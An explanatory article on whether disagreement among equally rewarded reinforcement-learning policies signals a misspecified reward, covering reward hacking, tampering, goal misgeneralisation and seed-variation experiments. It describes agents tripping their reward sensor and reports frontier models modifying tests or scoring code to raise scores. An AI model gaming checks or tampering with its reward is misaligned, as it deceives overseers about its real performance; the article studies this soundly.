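# Disagreement among diverse high-reward policies as a warning sign of misspecified objectives

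## When do policies earn the same reward but behave differently?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. A program turns the results of the agent's actions into a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward the next time. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network. Designers compare policies largely by the reward they earn, but two policies can earn the same reward and behave very differently. Some researchers treat such disagreement as a possible warning that the reward left out something the designers cared about.

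The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is what the training program computes in its place. The two rarely match fully, partly because a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

### A robot and three corridors

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It gets 10 points when a sensor at the delivery point registers a parcel and loses 0.1 points for every step. Three corridors, each 8 steps long, lead from the mail room to the sensor. The robot cannot get through the middle corridor without breaking a vase. Each route earns 10 − (8 × 0.1) = 9.2.

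*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way. The paper notes that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment in effect treats everything else as unimportant.

Ties of this kind are easy to come by, and the reason is arithmetical. Write R(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s, and N(s, a) for the number of times, on average, that a policy does so. These visit counts make up the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected reward is then

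J = Σ R(s, a) N(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. (With a discount, later visits count for less, but the form is the same.) A second policy with visit counts N′(s, a) earns exactly as much whenever Σ R(s, a) [N(s, a) − N′(s, a)] = 0. That is a single equation, while the number of visit counts grows with every state and action in the environment. The layout of the building restricts the counts too, but it usually leaves many ways to shift visits about without changing the total. When the robot switches from the north corridor to the south one, eight visits at −0.1 each disappear and eight others at −0.1 each replace them.

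The north and south routes serve the intended objective equally well, so the choice between them is benign. The choice between north and middle matters because the designers would want the vase left whole. Every route earns a reward of 9.2, so the rewards alone don't show which disagreement matters.

### Omissions, wrong rankings and wrong lessons

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from people, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation. In this form, the delivery robot's reward has a weight of 10 on a registered parcel, −0.1 on a step and 0 on a broken vase. Suppose the designers would have set the last weight to −5 if they had thought of it. The reward's fault is then that it omits this penalty, so training pushes the robot neither towards the vase nor away from it, and chance events in training determine which corridor it uses.

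If the middle corridor is one step shorter, that route earns 9.3, more than either of the others, and training favours breaking the vase. The reward now ranks the policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) bases its formal definition on such reversals. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it scores one strictly higher while the true reward scores the other strictly higher, so a tie under either reward does not count. By this test, the robot's reward is unhackable when the choice is among three equally long corridors, and hackable when the middle one is shorter.

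The same omission can also reverse a ranking, even when the corridors are equally long. A robot that goes north but wastes two steps scores 9.0 on both the proxy and the intended objective. The middle route scores 9.2 on the proxy but only 4.2 on the intended objective, which subtracts 5 points for the vase, so the proxy ranks the worse route higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all stochastic policies (policies that may pick their actions partly by chance), a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. An omission therefore produces a harmless-looking tie among some policies and a wrong ranking among others. A misspecified objective is a proxy reward that ranks some policies differently from the intended objective, including by tying policies when the designers prefer one.

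Reward hacking, in the broad sense, means earning high proxy reward in a way that serves the intended objective badly. Definitions differ on how badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says that a policy optimised for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. If the north route is the base policy, a robot that trains on the proxy and settles on the middle corridor is hacking its reward, because it earns a true reward of 4.2 against the base policy's 9.2. Yet the same three routes do not count as hackable under Skalse and colleagues' test. The base-policy definition is therefore more useful for catching bad outcomes when policies tie on proxy reward.

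Policies can also earn the same reward but behave differently when the reward is correct. Suppose the designers add the penalty for the vase and make the sensor foolproof, but the sensor stands at the east end of the building in every training run. A robot that has learned to take parcels to the sensor and a robot that has learned to take them to the east end will earn identical rewards. If the designers then move the sensor to the west wing, the second robot will still avoid the vase but will take its parcel to the wrong end of the building. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives the best-known case, a video-game agent that was trained with a coin at the end of the level and, when the coin is moved, ignores it and runs to the end.

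The robot in the west-wing example has kept its skills, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a plain failure such as getting stuck against a wall. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the problem arises because several versions of a network can do well in training and behave differently afterwards. Which version the designers get depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, including the random initial weights. Visit counts from training will not reveal the difference because, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, an occupancy measure does not determine what a policy would do in states it never reaches.

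So if a designer moves the sensor and two robots then behave differently, the designer has found a real problem. Rewriting the reward would not fix it, but training with the sensor in many places might.

### When the robot trips the sensor

If the robot could also reach the sensor's cable in a single step, it could trip the sensor without delivering anything. It would collect 10 points, lose 0.1 for the step and end the run with 9.9, while the parcel stayed in the mail room.

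| Policy | Steps | Proxy reward | Value on the intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| South corridor | 8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Middle corridor, vase broken | 8 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Tripping the sensor | 1 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

This is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that measures or computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that awards the 10 points, from tampering with the information that reaches it. The robot's trick is the second kind. The paper does not count "gaming" a reward function as tampering. A robot would be gaming its reward if it repeatedly carried the same parcel past a working sensor under rules that let it score each time.

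Researchers classify reward tampering differently. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. This is the most convenient classification, since a tampering policy clearly earns high proxy reward and serves the intended objective badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was supposed to learn the task but learned about the reward mechanism instead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking by whether the reward needs repair or the environment needs more constraints, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. By that division, the delivery robot's problem is mainly its environment, since covering its cable would help more than changing its reward.

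AI models already behave this way. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores on programming and research tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) still found that AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work. The rate may be falling, however. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

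Before looking for disagreement, we need to define "nearly the same reward." Shihab and colleagues do so by fixing a class of policies and a tolerance ε. The near-optimal set contains every policy π in the class for which J(best) − J(π) ≤ ε, where J(best) is the highest reward available. The choice of class matters because auditors may care only about the policies that a particular training process can produce, but the choice of tolerance matters even more, as the robot example shows.

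Suppose the class contains only the policies in the table. Before the robot can reach the cable, the best reward is 9.2, and the three corridor policies are in the near-optimal set at any tolerance. Once it can reach the cable, the tampering policy outscores all three with a reward of 9.9. With a tolerance of 0.5, the cut-off is 9.4 and the set contains only the tampering policy, so there is no disagreement to notice. With a tolerance of 0.8, the cut-off is 9.1 and the set contains all four policies.

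When policies are neural networks, nobody can simply list all the near-optimal ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing the exact set is generally intractable, and instead uses an "empirical" set of the near-optimal models that the chosen training procedures happen to reach. Comparing the models in this set won't reveal disagreement with policies that those procedures never reach.

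### From Rashomon to underspecification

Statisticians observed that very different models can perform about equally well before this became a concern for AI agents. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to the same incident agree on the facts but tell very different stories. In his simplest example, a statistician must pick the best five of 30 candidate variables for a prediction problem. There are about 140,000 ways to pick them, and in general many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. In the three such equations Breiman wrote out, only one variable appears in more than one equation. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

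*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues that different models can fit the same data equally well because information about the real world is lost at several stages, leaving gaps that can be interpreted in more than one way. A proxy reward leaves gaps in much the same way.

Researchers later called the group of equally good models a Rashomon set, and the near-optimal set is the same idea applied to policies. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described a training process as underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Their experiments compared models that usually differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Models that fit the training signal equally well can still behave differently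 in new situations. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, connects the two terms and doubts that averaging the models is enough. He thinks the remedy lies in how people set up the problem, including stating more precisely what they require of a model.

The term "Rashomon effect" needs some care when applied to policies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* distinguishes the number of near-optimal models from how far their predictions differ, and both of these from how far the models rely on different inputs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) use the term only for policies that take identical actions in every state but differ internally, for instance in which inputs carry the most weight. Watching such policies act would never reveal a disagreement, whereas the warning sign discussed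 here is a difference in what policies do.

Disagreement is also harder to detect between policies than between Breiman's equations. We can compare two equations by giving them the same inputs, but a policy's actions affect which situations it encounters next. Shihab and colleagues stress that policies with equal reward may differ only in rare states or under special trigger conditions. An observer who never tests the policies in those cases will miss the disagreement.

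Several trained policies may earn nearly the same reward even though some go north, some go south and one breaks a vase. They may also all behave the same way, either because the reward is sound or because they have all learned to tamper with it. When high-reward policies disagree, how strongly does that indicate that the reward omits something the designers wanted, or that a policy is tampering with it? How much should agreement reassure the designers?

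## What does disagreement between equally rewarded policies prove?

Disagreement between two equally rewarded policies proves only that the proxy reward does not fully determine behaviour. If the reward also contains an error, one policy may do worse than the other on the intended objective. A short calculation gives the largest possible gap.

### How far apart can two tied policies be?

Visit counts depend on how long a run lasts, so it is easier to compare policies by shares. Let d(s, a) be the share of its steps on which a policy takes action a in state s, so that all the shares add up to 1. (When later steps count for less by a discount factor γ, *Correlated Proxies* gets shares by multiplying the discounted counts by 1 − γ.) The policy's average reward per step is then

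J = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

or d · r for short.

Call the proxy reward r, and let r* be a reward that captures the intended objective in full. For two policies i and j, the gap in true value is (d_i − d_j) · r*. Since r* equals the proxy plus the proxy's error, r + (r* − r), the gap splits in two:

(d_i − d_j) · r* = (d_i − d_j) · r + (d_i − d_j) · (r* − r).

The first term on the right is the difference in proxy reward, which is zero when the policies tie. The whole gap then comes from the second term, which multiplies each difference in behaviour by the reward's error at that point.

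Now let E be the largest error, ignoring its sign, at any pair of state and action. The gap cannot exceed E times the sum of the absolute differences |d_i − d_j|. Half of that sum is the total-variation distance, D, which is the share of its steps that one policy would have to reallocate to match the other. So for tied policies

gap ≤ 2 × D × E.

If the distance is 0.1 and the largest error is 1, the gap is at most 0.2 points per step. It reaches 0.2 only if the proxy is a full point too low wherever one policy spends more time than the other and a full point too high wherever it spends less. Policies in a near-optimal set may not tie exactly, so with a tolerance of ε per step, the first term can add as much as ε and the limit becomes ε + 2DE. A tolerance of 0.05 would raise the limit from 0.2 to 0.25.

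The limit halves when all the errors have the same sign, as they do when the reward's only flaw is a missing penalty. Only the spread between the highest and lowest error matters, because adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's score by the same amount. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves the matching inequality for a reward that ranges from 0 to r_max: two policies' total discounted rewards differ by at most D × r_max / (1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − γ converts an average per step into a total. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the gap by 100, so 0.2 points per step becomes 20 points overall.

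For the delivery robot, the limit is far above the real gap. The north and middle corridors share no steps, so the distance between those two policies is 1, the maximum. The largest error is the missing 5-point penalty for the vase. The limit is therefore 2 × 1 × 5 = 10 points per step, or 80 over an eight-step run, while the real gap is 5. The north and south corridors also share no steps, so their limit is also 80 points even though their real gap is zero, which means distance alone cannot distinguish the harmless choice from the harmful one.

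A small distance isn't necessarily safe either. If the largest error is 10,000, a distance of 0.001 still allows a gap of 20 points per step. Designers rarely know the largest error, since computing it requires knowing the intended reward. *Correlated Proxies* reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Why agreement can hide a shared error

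The formula limits how much two policies can differ in true value, but it doesn't show how either compares with a good policy. If two robots both trip the sensor in the same way, the distance between their policies is zero and so is the gap in true value, but each run is worth −0.1 to the designers when 9.2 was possible. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness, because models that agree may share an error.

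How badly a proxy-optimal policy can perform depends on the distance between the proxy reward and the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves that a distance of this kind limits how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. Comparing policies with one another does not measure that distance.

Optimising a misspecified objective can itself make policies agree. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies proxies that count only some of the attributes people value. It proves that if optimising such a proxy converges, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the agent keeps moving resources from those attributes to the counted ones. Well-optimised agents would therefore all neglect the same attributes. The paper also shows that the true reward can fall arbitrarily low, but Skalse and colleagues point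 out that this second result applies only to environments with diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

A small mistake in the proxy can have the same effect. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal worth a large reward M, and must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy stays there permanently and can average M/20 per step. This is much less than M but more than an agent averages by pursuing the goal, so agents trained to maximise this proxy would all stop in the intermediate state.

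Agreement with a policy that people already trust is much better evidence. If a new policy stays close to one with known true value, the formula limits how far it can fall below that value. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this idea to train an agent to match an expert's behaviour. It proves that the agent performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, even if nobody recovers that reward. *Correlated Proxies* applies a similar idea to reward hacking by penalising a policy when its occupancy measure moves away from that of a base policy. This raised the true reward in all the environments the paper tested.

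### Four cases for the delivery robot

Several robots trained on one proxy reward may agree or disagree, and the reward may be sound or misspecified.

| | Sound reward | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots agree** | The reward penalises breaking the vase, and the north corridor is the shortest. All the robots go north. | The robots can reach the sensor's cable. All of them trip the sensor and leave the parcel in the mail room. |
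| **Robots disagree** | The reward penalises breaking the vase, and the north and south corridors are equally long. Some robots go north and some go south. | The reward omits the vase, and all three corridors are equally long. Some robots go north and some break the vase. |

A designer who treats disagreement as a sign of a misspecified objective will wrongly suspect a problem when robots split harmlessly between north and south. The designer will also miss the problem when all the robots trip the sensor, because those robots agree.

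The table leaves out some mixed cases. Suppose the reward omits the vase, but the robots happen to split between north and south, with none in the middle. The warning is correct because the reward is faulty, but the disagreement has nothing to do with the fault. A designer who investigates will find two harmless routes and may stop looking. The robots might also all happen to go north under the same faulty reward. They would then agree and behave well until something pushed one of them into the middle corridor.

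Disagreement does prove misspecification when two policies tie on the proxy but the designers prefer one of them, because the intended objective then doesn't rate them equally. The formula, rearranged as E ≥ gap / (2D), also gives a minimum size for the error. Designers who value the intact vase at 5 points per run, or 0.625 per step, can infer that the reward is wrong somewhere by at least 0.625 / 2 ≈ 0.31 points. This is a weak lower bound, since the actual error is 5, but it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the reward left out. If the policies only nearly tie, the gap must exceed the tolerance before it shows any error, and both rewards must use the same scale.

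### When can a proxy be hacked at all?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example of a cleaning robot shows that hackability and disagreement between equally rewarded policies do not always occur together.

A homeowner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable, meaning that switching from one set of clean rooms to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the homeowner's score. Yet a robot that cleans all three rooms and a robot that skips the kitchen both score 2 points on the proxy. The homeowner prefers the first robot, and comparing the two would reveal that the proxy leaves out the kitchen.

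Now suppose the homeowner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3 points, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. This proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone (2 points against 1), while the homeowner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5). But cleaning every room is the best policy under both rewards, so robots that fully optimise this hackable proxy will agree with each other and do what the homeowner wants.

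Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable when all stochastic policies are considered. They also prove that considering only policies with high proxy reward doesn't help, even though training is unlikely to produce the others. If the set contains every policy within some tolerance above zero of the highest proxy reward, a proxy that isn't constant still ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, unless the two rank all of them identically.

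*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the possible occupancy measures as a solid shape with flat sides and |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 30 dimensions. Reward increases along one direction in this space, so policies that earn the same reward can still differ in the other 29 dimensions. If the direction of increase differs at all between the proxy and the true reward, moving in some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A near-optimal set that includes stochastic policies has volume, so there is always room for a small step in that direction.

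This result makes the mere existence of disagreement weaker evidence of a misspecified reward. Every imperfect, non-constant proxy has a harmful reversal somewhere in its near-optimal set, though it may be tiny. But a perfect reward also has near-optimal policies that differ from one another, because its near-optimal set has volume too. Finding two different high-reward policies therefore cannot show whether the reward is sound. Which policies training produces and how much they differ matter more.

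Designers always compare a finite number of trained policies, and the theory is less restrictive in that case. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem missed: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The counts of two policies always do, so the result does not apply to a pair. With only a north robot and a middle robot, any proxy that isn't constant across them either ranks them correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverses them, which makes it hackable.

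The proof for finite sets also shows where ties come from. Skalse and colleagues start with the true reward and gradually change it until it reverses the ranking of two policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies must tie. The same happens with the delivery robot's north and middle routes, which are ranked correctly when the middle corridor is a step longer, and in reverse when it is a step shorter. A harmful tie can therefore mean that a slight change would make the policies agree on the wrong route.

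Hackability does not mean that training will cause damage. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and optimised imperfect proxies in each with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. This figure does not include other ways a proxy can fail, but it shows that a visible decline is much rarer than hackability.

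Training agents in an inaccurate simulation of their environment can also produce a wrong ranking, even when the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for this case. On large sets of policies, a simulator that isn't equivalent to the real environment will almost inevitably rank some pair in the wrong order.

### Different rewards with the same best policies

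So far the reward has been fixed and the policies have varied. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and usually many rewards could have produced the same policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to how people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. A reward is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would narrow it down only to a group of candidates.

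Some differences between the candidates are harmless. Suppose the designers give the delivery robot 1 point whenever it enters the lobby and take 1 point away whenever it leaves. Ignoring discounting, a robot that passes through gains nothing, so the ranking of routes stays the same. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to each state. Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other through potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same.

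The largest error E can therefore be a poor guide to whether two rewards rank policies the same way. The lobby rule changes the reward by a full point in places without changing any ranking, while two rewards with tiny values can be almost equal numerically yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that first removes differences that don't affect the ranking and puts both rewards on the same scale. It equals zero only if the rewards rank all policies alike.

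Sharing the same optimal policies is a looser requirement than ranking all policies alike. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition. Take any function Ψ that assigns a value to each state. A second reward has the same optimal policies as the first if, for some such Ψ and every state s and action a,

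expected value of [r₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under the first reward. In words, the optimal actions must all be worth the same, and every other action must be worth less, but it doesn't matter how much less.

When the side corridors are open, a vase penalty of 5 and a penalty of 5,000 both make north and south the delivery robot's only optimal routes, so watching optimal robots can't show which penalty they were given. If the intended penalty is 5,000 and the proxy's is 5, the proxy and the intended objective have the same optimal policies, so every disagreement between optimal robots is benign.

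When builders close both side corridors, a robot trained with a penalty of 5 breaks the vase and delivers the parcel, because doing so earns it 4.2. With a penalty of 5,000, it would do better to leave the parcel where it is. Robots trained on the smaller penalty could agree perfectly both before and after the corridors close, but be wrong only afterward.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version of this for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose a robot's step onto a wet floor ends on a dry tile half the time and in a puddle the other half. Training data may determine only the average reward of that step. One possible reward gives 0 for both outcomes, and another gives +10 for the dry tile and −10 for the puddle. Both average 0, so they rank all policies the same way in the training building. In a building where the step always ends in a puddle, the first gives 0 and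 the second −10. In general, if the data determine only such averages, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment responds to actions differently. The guarantee fails this completely only because the reward depends on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

### Don't most tasks have many good solutions?

We should expect policies to disagree even when the reward is perfect. Gross and colleagues treat it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies, and say these typically follow different strategies. For example, an agent that must get around an obstacle can often pass it on either side. Shihab and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every action earns 1 point, so every policy is optimal. Each policy takes an unusual action on one branch of the environment, and we cannot tell from the rewards whether that action is a harmless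 habit or a planted fault.

Disagreement can occur for most misspecified rewards and still be nearly useless as a warning if it is almost as common for sound ones. Suppose half of all proxy rewards are misspecified, and that trained policies disagree for 90% of the misspecified rewards and 80% of the sound ones. (These rates are invented for illustration; real ones vary with the task and training method.) Disagreement then raises the probability of misspecification only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

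The obvious reply is to count only differences in features that people care about. Abbeel and Ng describe each state by a list of features, such as whether a car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. For each policy, they calculate the expected discounted total of each feature and write the list of totals as μ. The difference in true value between two policies is then w · (μ_i − μ_j), where w is the list of weights. If the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, this difference cannot exceed the length of the vector μ_i − μ_j. Policies with the same feature totals are therefore equally good, even if they behave differently in other ways.

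If we describe each of the delivery robot's routes by its number of parcels, steps and broken vases, the north and south routes are both (1, 8, 0) and the middle route is (1, 8, 1). The harmless disagreement between north and south no longer shows up, but the harmful one still does because the robot breaks a vase on the middle route.

But this works only if someone thought to list vases. Designers who thought of them may still have left them out of the reward because they didn't know how much weight to give them. Abbeel and Ng could name many things that matter in driving, such as a safe following distance and a reasonable speed, but did not believe they could confidently weight them. Designers can therefore compare policies on a longer list of features than they could sensibly build into a reward, and differences on that list can reveal something the reward ignores.

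The list of features will still have gaps, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest amount of true reward the features miss in any state. The comparison remains useful if that amount is small, but if the list omits the feature that matters most, two policies can have identical feature totals and very different true values.

Filtering by features therefore reduces false alarms but misses more misspecified rewards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after filtering, policies still disagree for 60% of misspecified rewards and 10% of sound ones. Disagreement then raises the chance that a reward is misspecified from 50% to about 86%, which would justify an investigation. Agreement lowers it only to about 31%, because the filter misses 40% of misspecified rewards.

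## How far do policies diverge when only the random seed changes?

The simplest way to look for disagreement is to train a policy several times, changing only the random seed. The proxy reward, the network and the settings stay the same, so any difference between the resulting policies comes from chance. Such experiments have found results ranging from near-identical behaviour to opposite choices, depending largely on which situations the researchers tested.

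### Equal scores, unequal stress tests

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) set the pattern for these experiments. The researchers first checked that the retrained models scored about equally on ordinary test data. They then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that such data don't cover, such as accuracy on damaged images or on one group of patients. They counted a wide spread in the stress-test results as evidence of underspecification if ordinary scores didn't predict it and noise couldn't explain it. Retraining reaches only some of the near-optimal models, so the paper calls the method a conservative indicator of underspecification.

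The spread between seeds matters because some flaws produce no spread. The paper mentions a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training images, so any model that did well on those images would have used them, and retraining would have reproduced the flaw. Underspecification instead gives identically trained models different flaws, and only flaws that differ between models show up as disagreement.

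A simulated epidemic shows how models can fit the same data and still disagree. In the paper's simulation, infected people pass on a disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but neither β nor D. If infections grow at a rate of 0.3 per day, the disease could have β = 1.3 and D = 1, or β = 0.35 and D = 20. In the model, the peak share of people infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is about 3% in the first case and 58% in the second. In the paper's simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start. Epidemiologists avoid this by using outside evidence, such as how long patients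 carry the virus.

The researchers found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a common photo-recognition test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation rose only to 0.3 points.

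Copies with similar accuracy can also disagree often. On ObjectNet, a set of photos showing familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but pairs of copies gave different answers on 51% of the photos. Pairs differed on about 25% of ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. Some of the increase is expected, since models that make more mistakes have more ways to differ.

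Medical classifiers also varied across seeds. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random weights at the start of their final training stage. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set, and the researchers judged that the smaller sample did not easily explain this (p = 0.007). A similar test of skin-condition classifiers gave less clear results. Accuracy varied noticeably for two skin types, but sampling noise could account for most of the variation for one of them, so a wide spread on a small group of test cases may not be real disagreement.

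The researchers also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. Each version's ratings had a correlation with human judgements of between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested for stereotypes by checking, for instance, whether a version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A version's accuracy barely predicted how much it relied on stereotypes, so a version could rate sentences accurately without relying on them heavily.

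### A coin that every agent ignores

These models made predictions and did not act in an environment. The best-known early experiments in reinforcement learning gave the opposite result. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents' mistakes were consistent across several seeds. In CoinRun, the video game in which they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it, so comparing them with one another would have given little warning.

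It was more revealing to compare two parts of a single agent, the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. The two had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the actor moving right and the critic assigning high value to the wall.

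Success rates can hide the problem. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent therefore probably picked up most of its coins by accident.

More varied training reduces the error. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent could then find it anywhere in the level.

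Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. In another version, the goal was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

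### A thousand agents in one maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where this preference came from. They first noticed a flaw in the original test: it shrank the images the agents received, which made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler five-by-five maze with clearly visible objects and no dead ends. This cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes.

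In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed between agents. The seed determined both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects.

The researchers measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading straight for one object may step on the other along the way. This happened about 20% of the time when the other object was invisible, so the researchers treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

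The same reward and training method produced competent agents that made opposite choices. When given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, mostly without losing skill.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the difference to how the agents receive colour. Each image is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either of those grids. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line, while an agent that relies on the green grid can see both. The reward does not favour either grid.

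To test this idea, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour grid.

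This explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape too. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one grid. They expected these agents to behave alike, but the agents split about evenly between preferring a yellow line and preferring a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

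Some differences were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. A designer who trained ten agents this way would have about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

All these differences appeared only on altered test levels. Each training maze contained a single object, so an agent that went straight to it earned the full reward whichever grid it used. More testing on the same kind of maze would not have revealed these differences.

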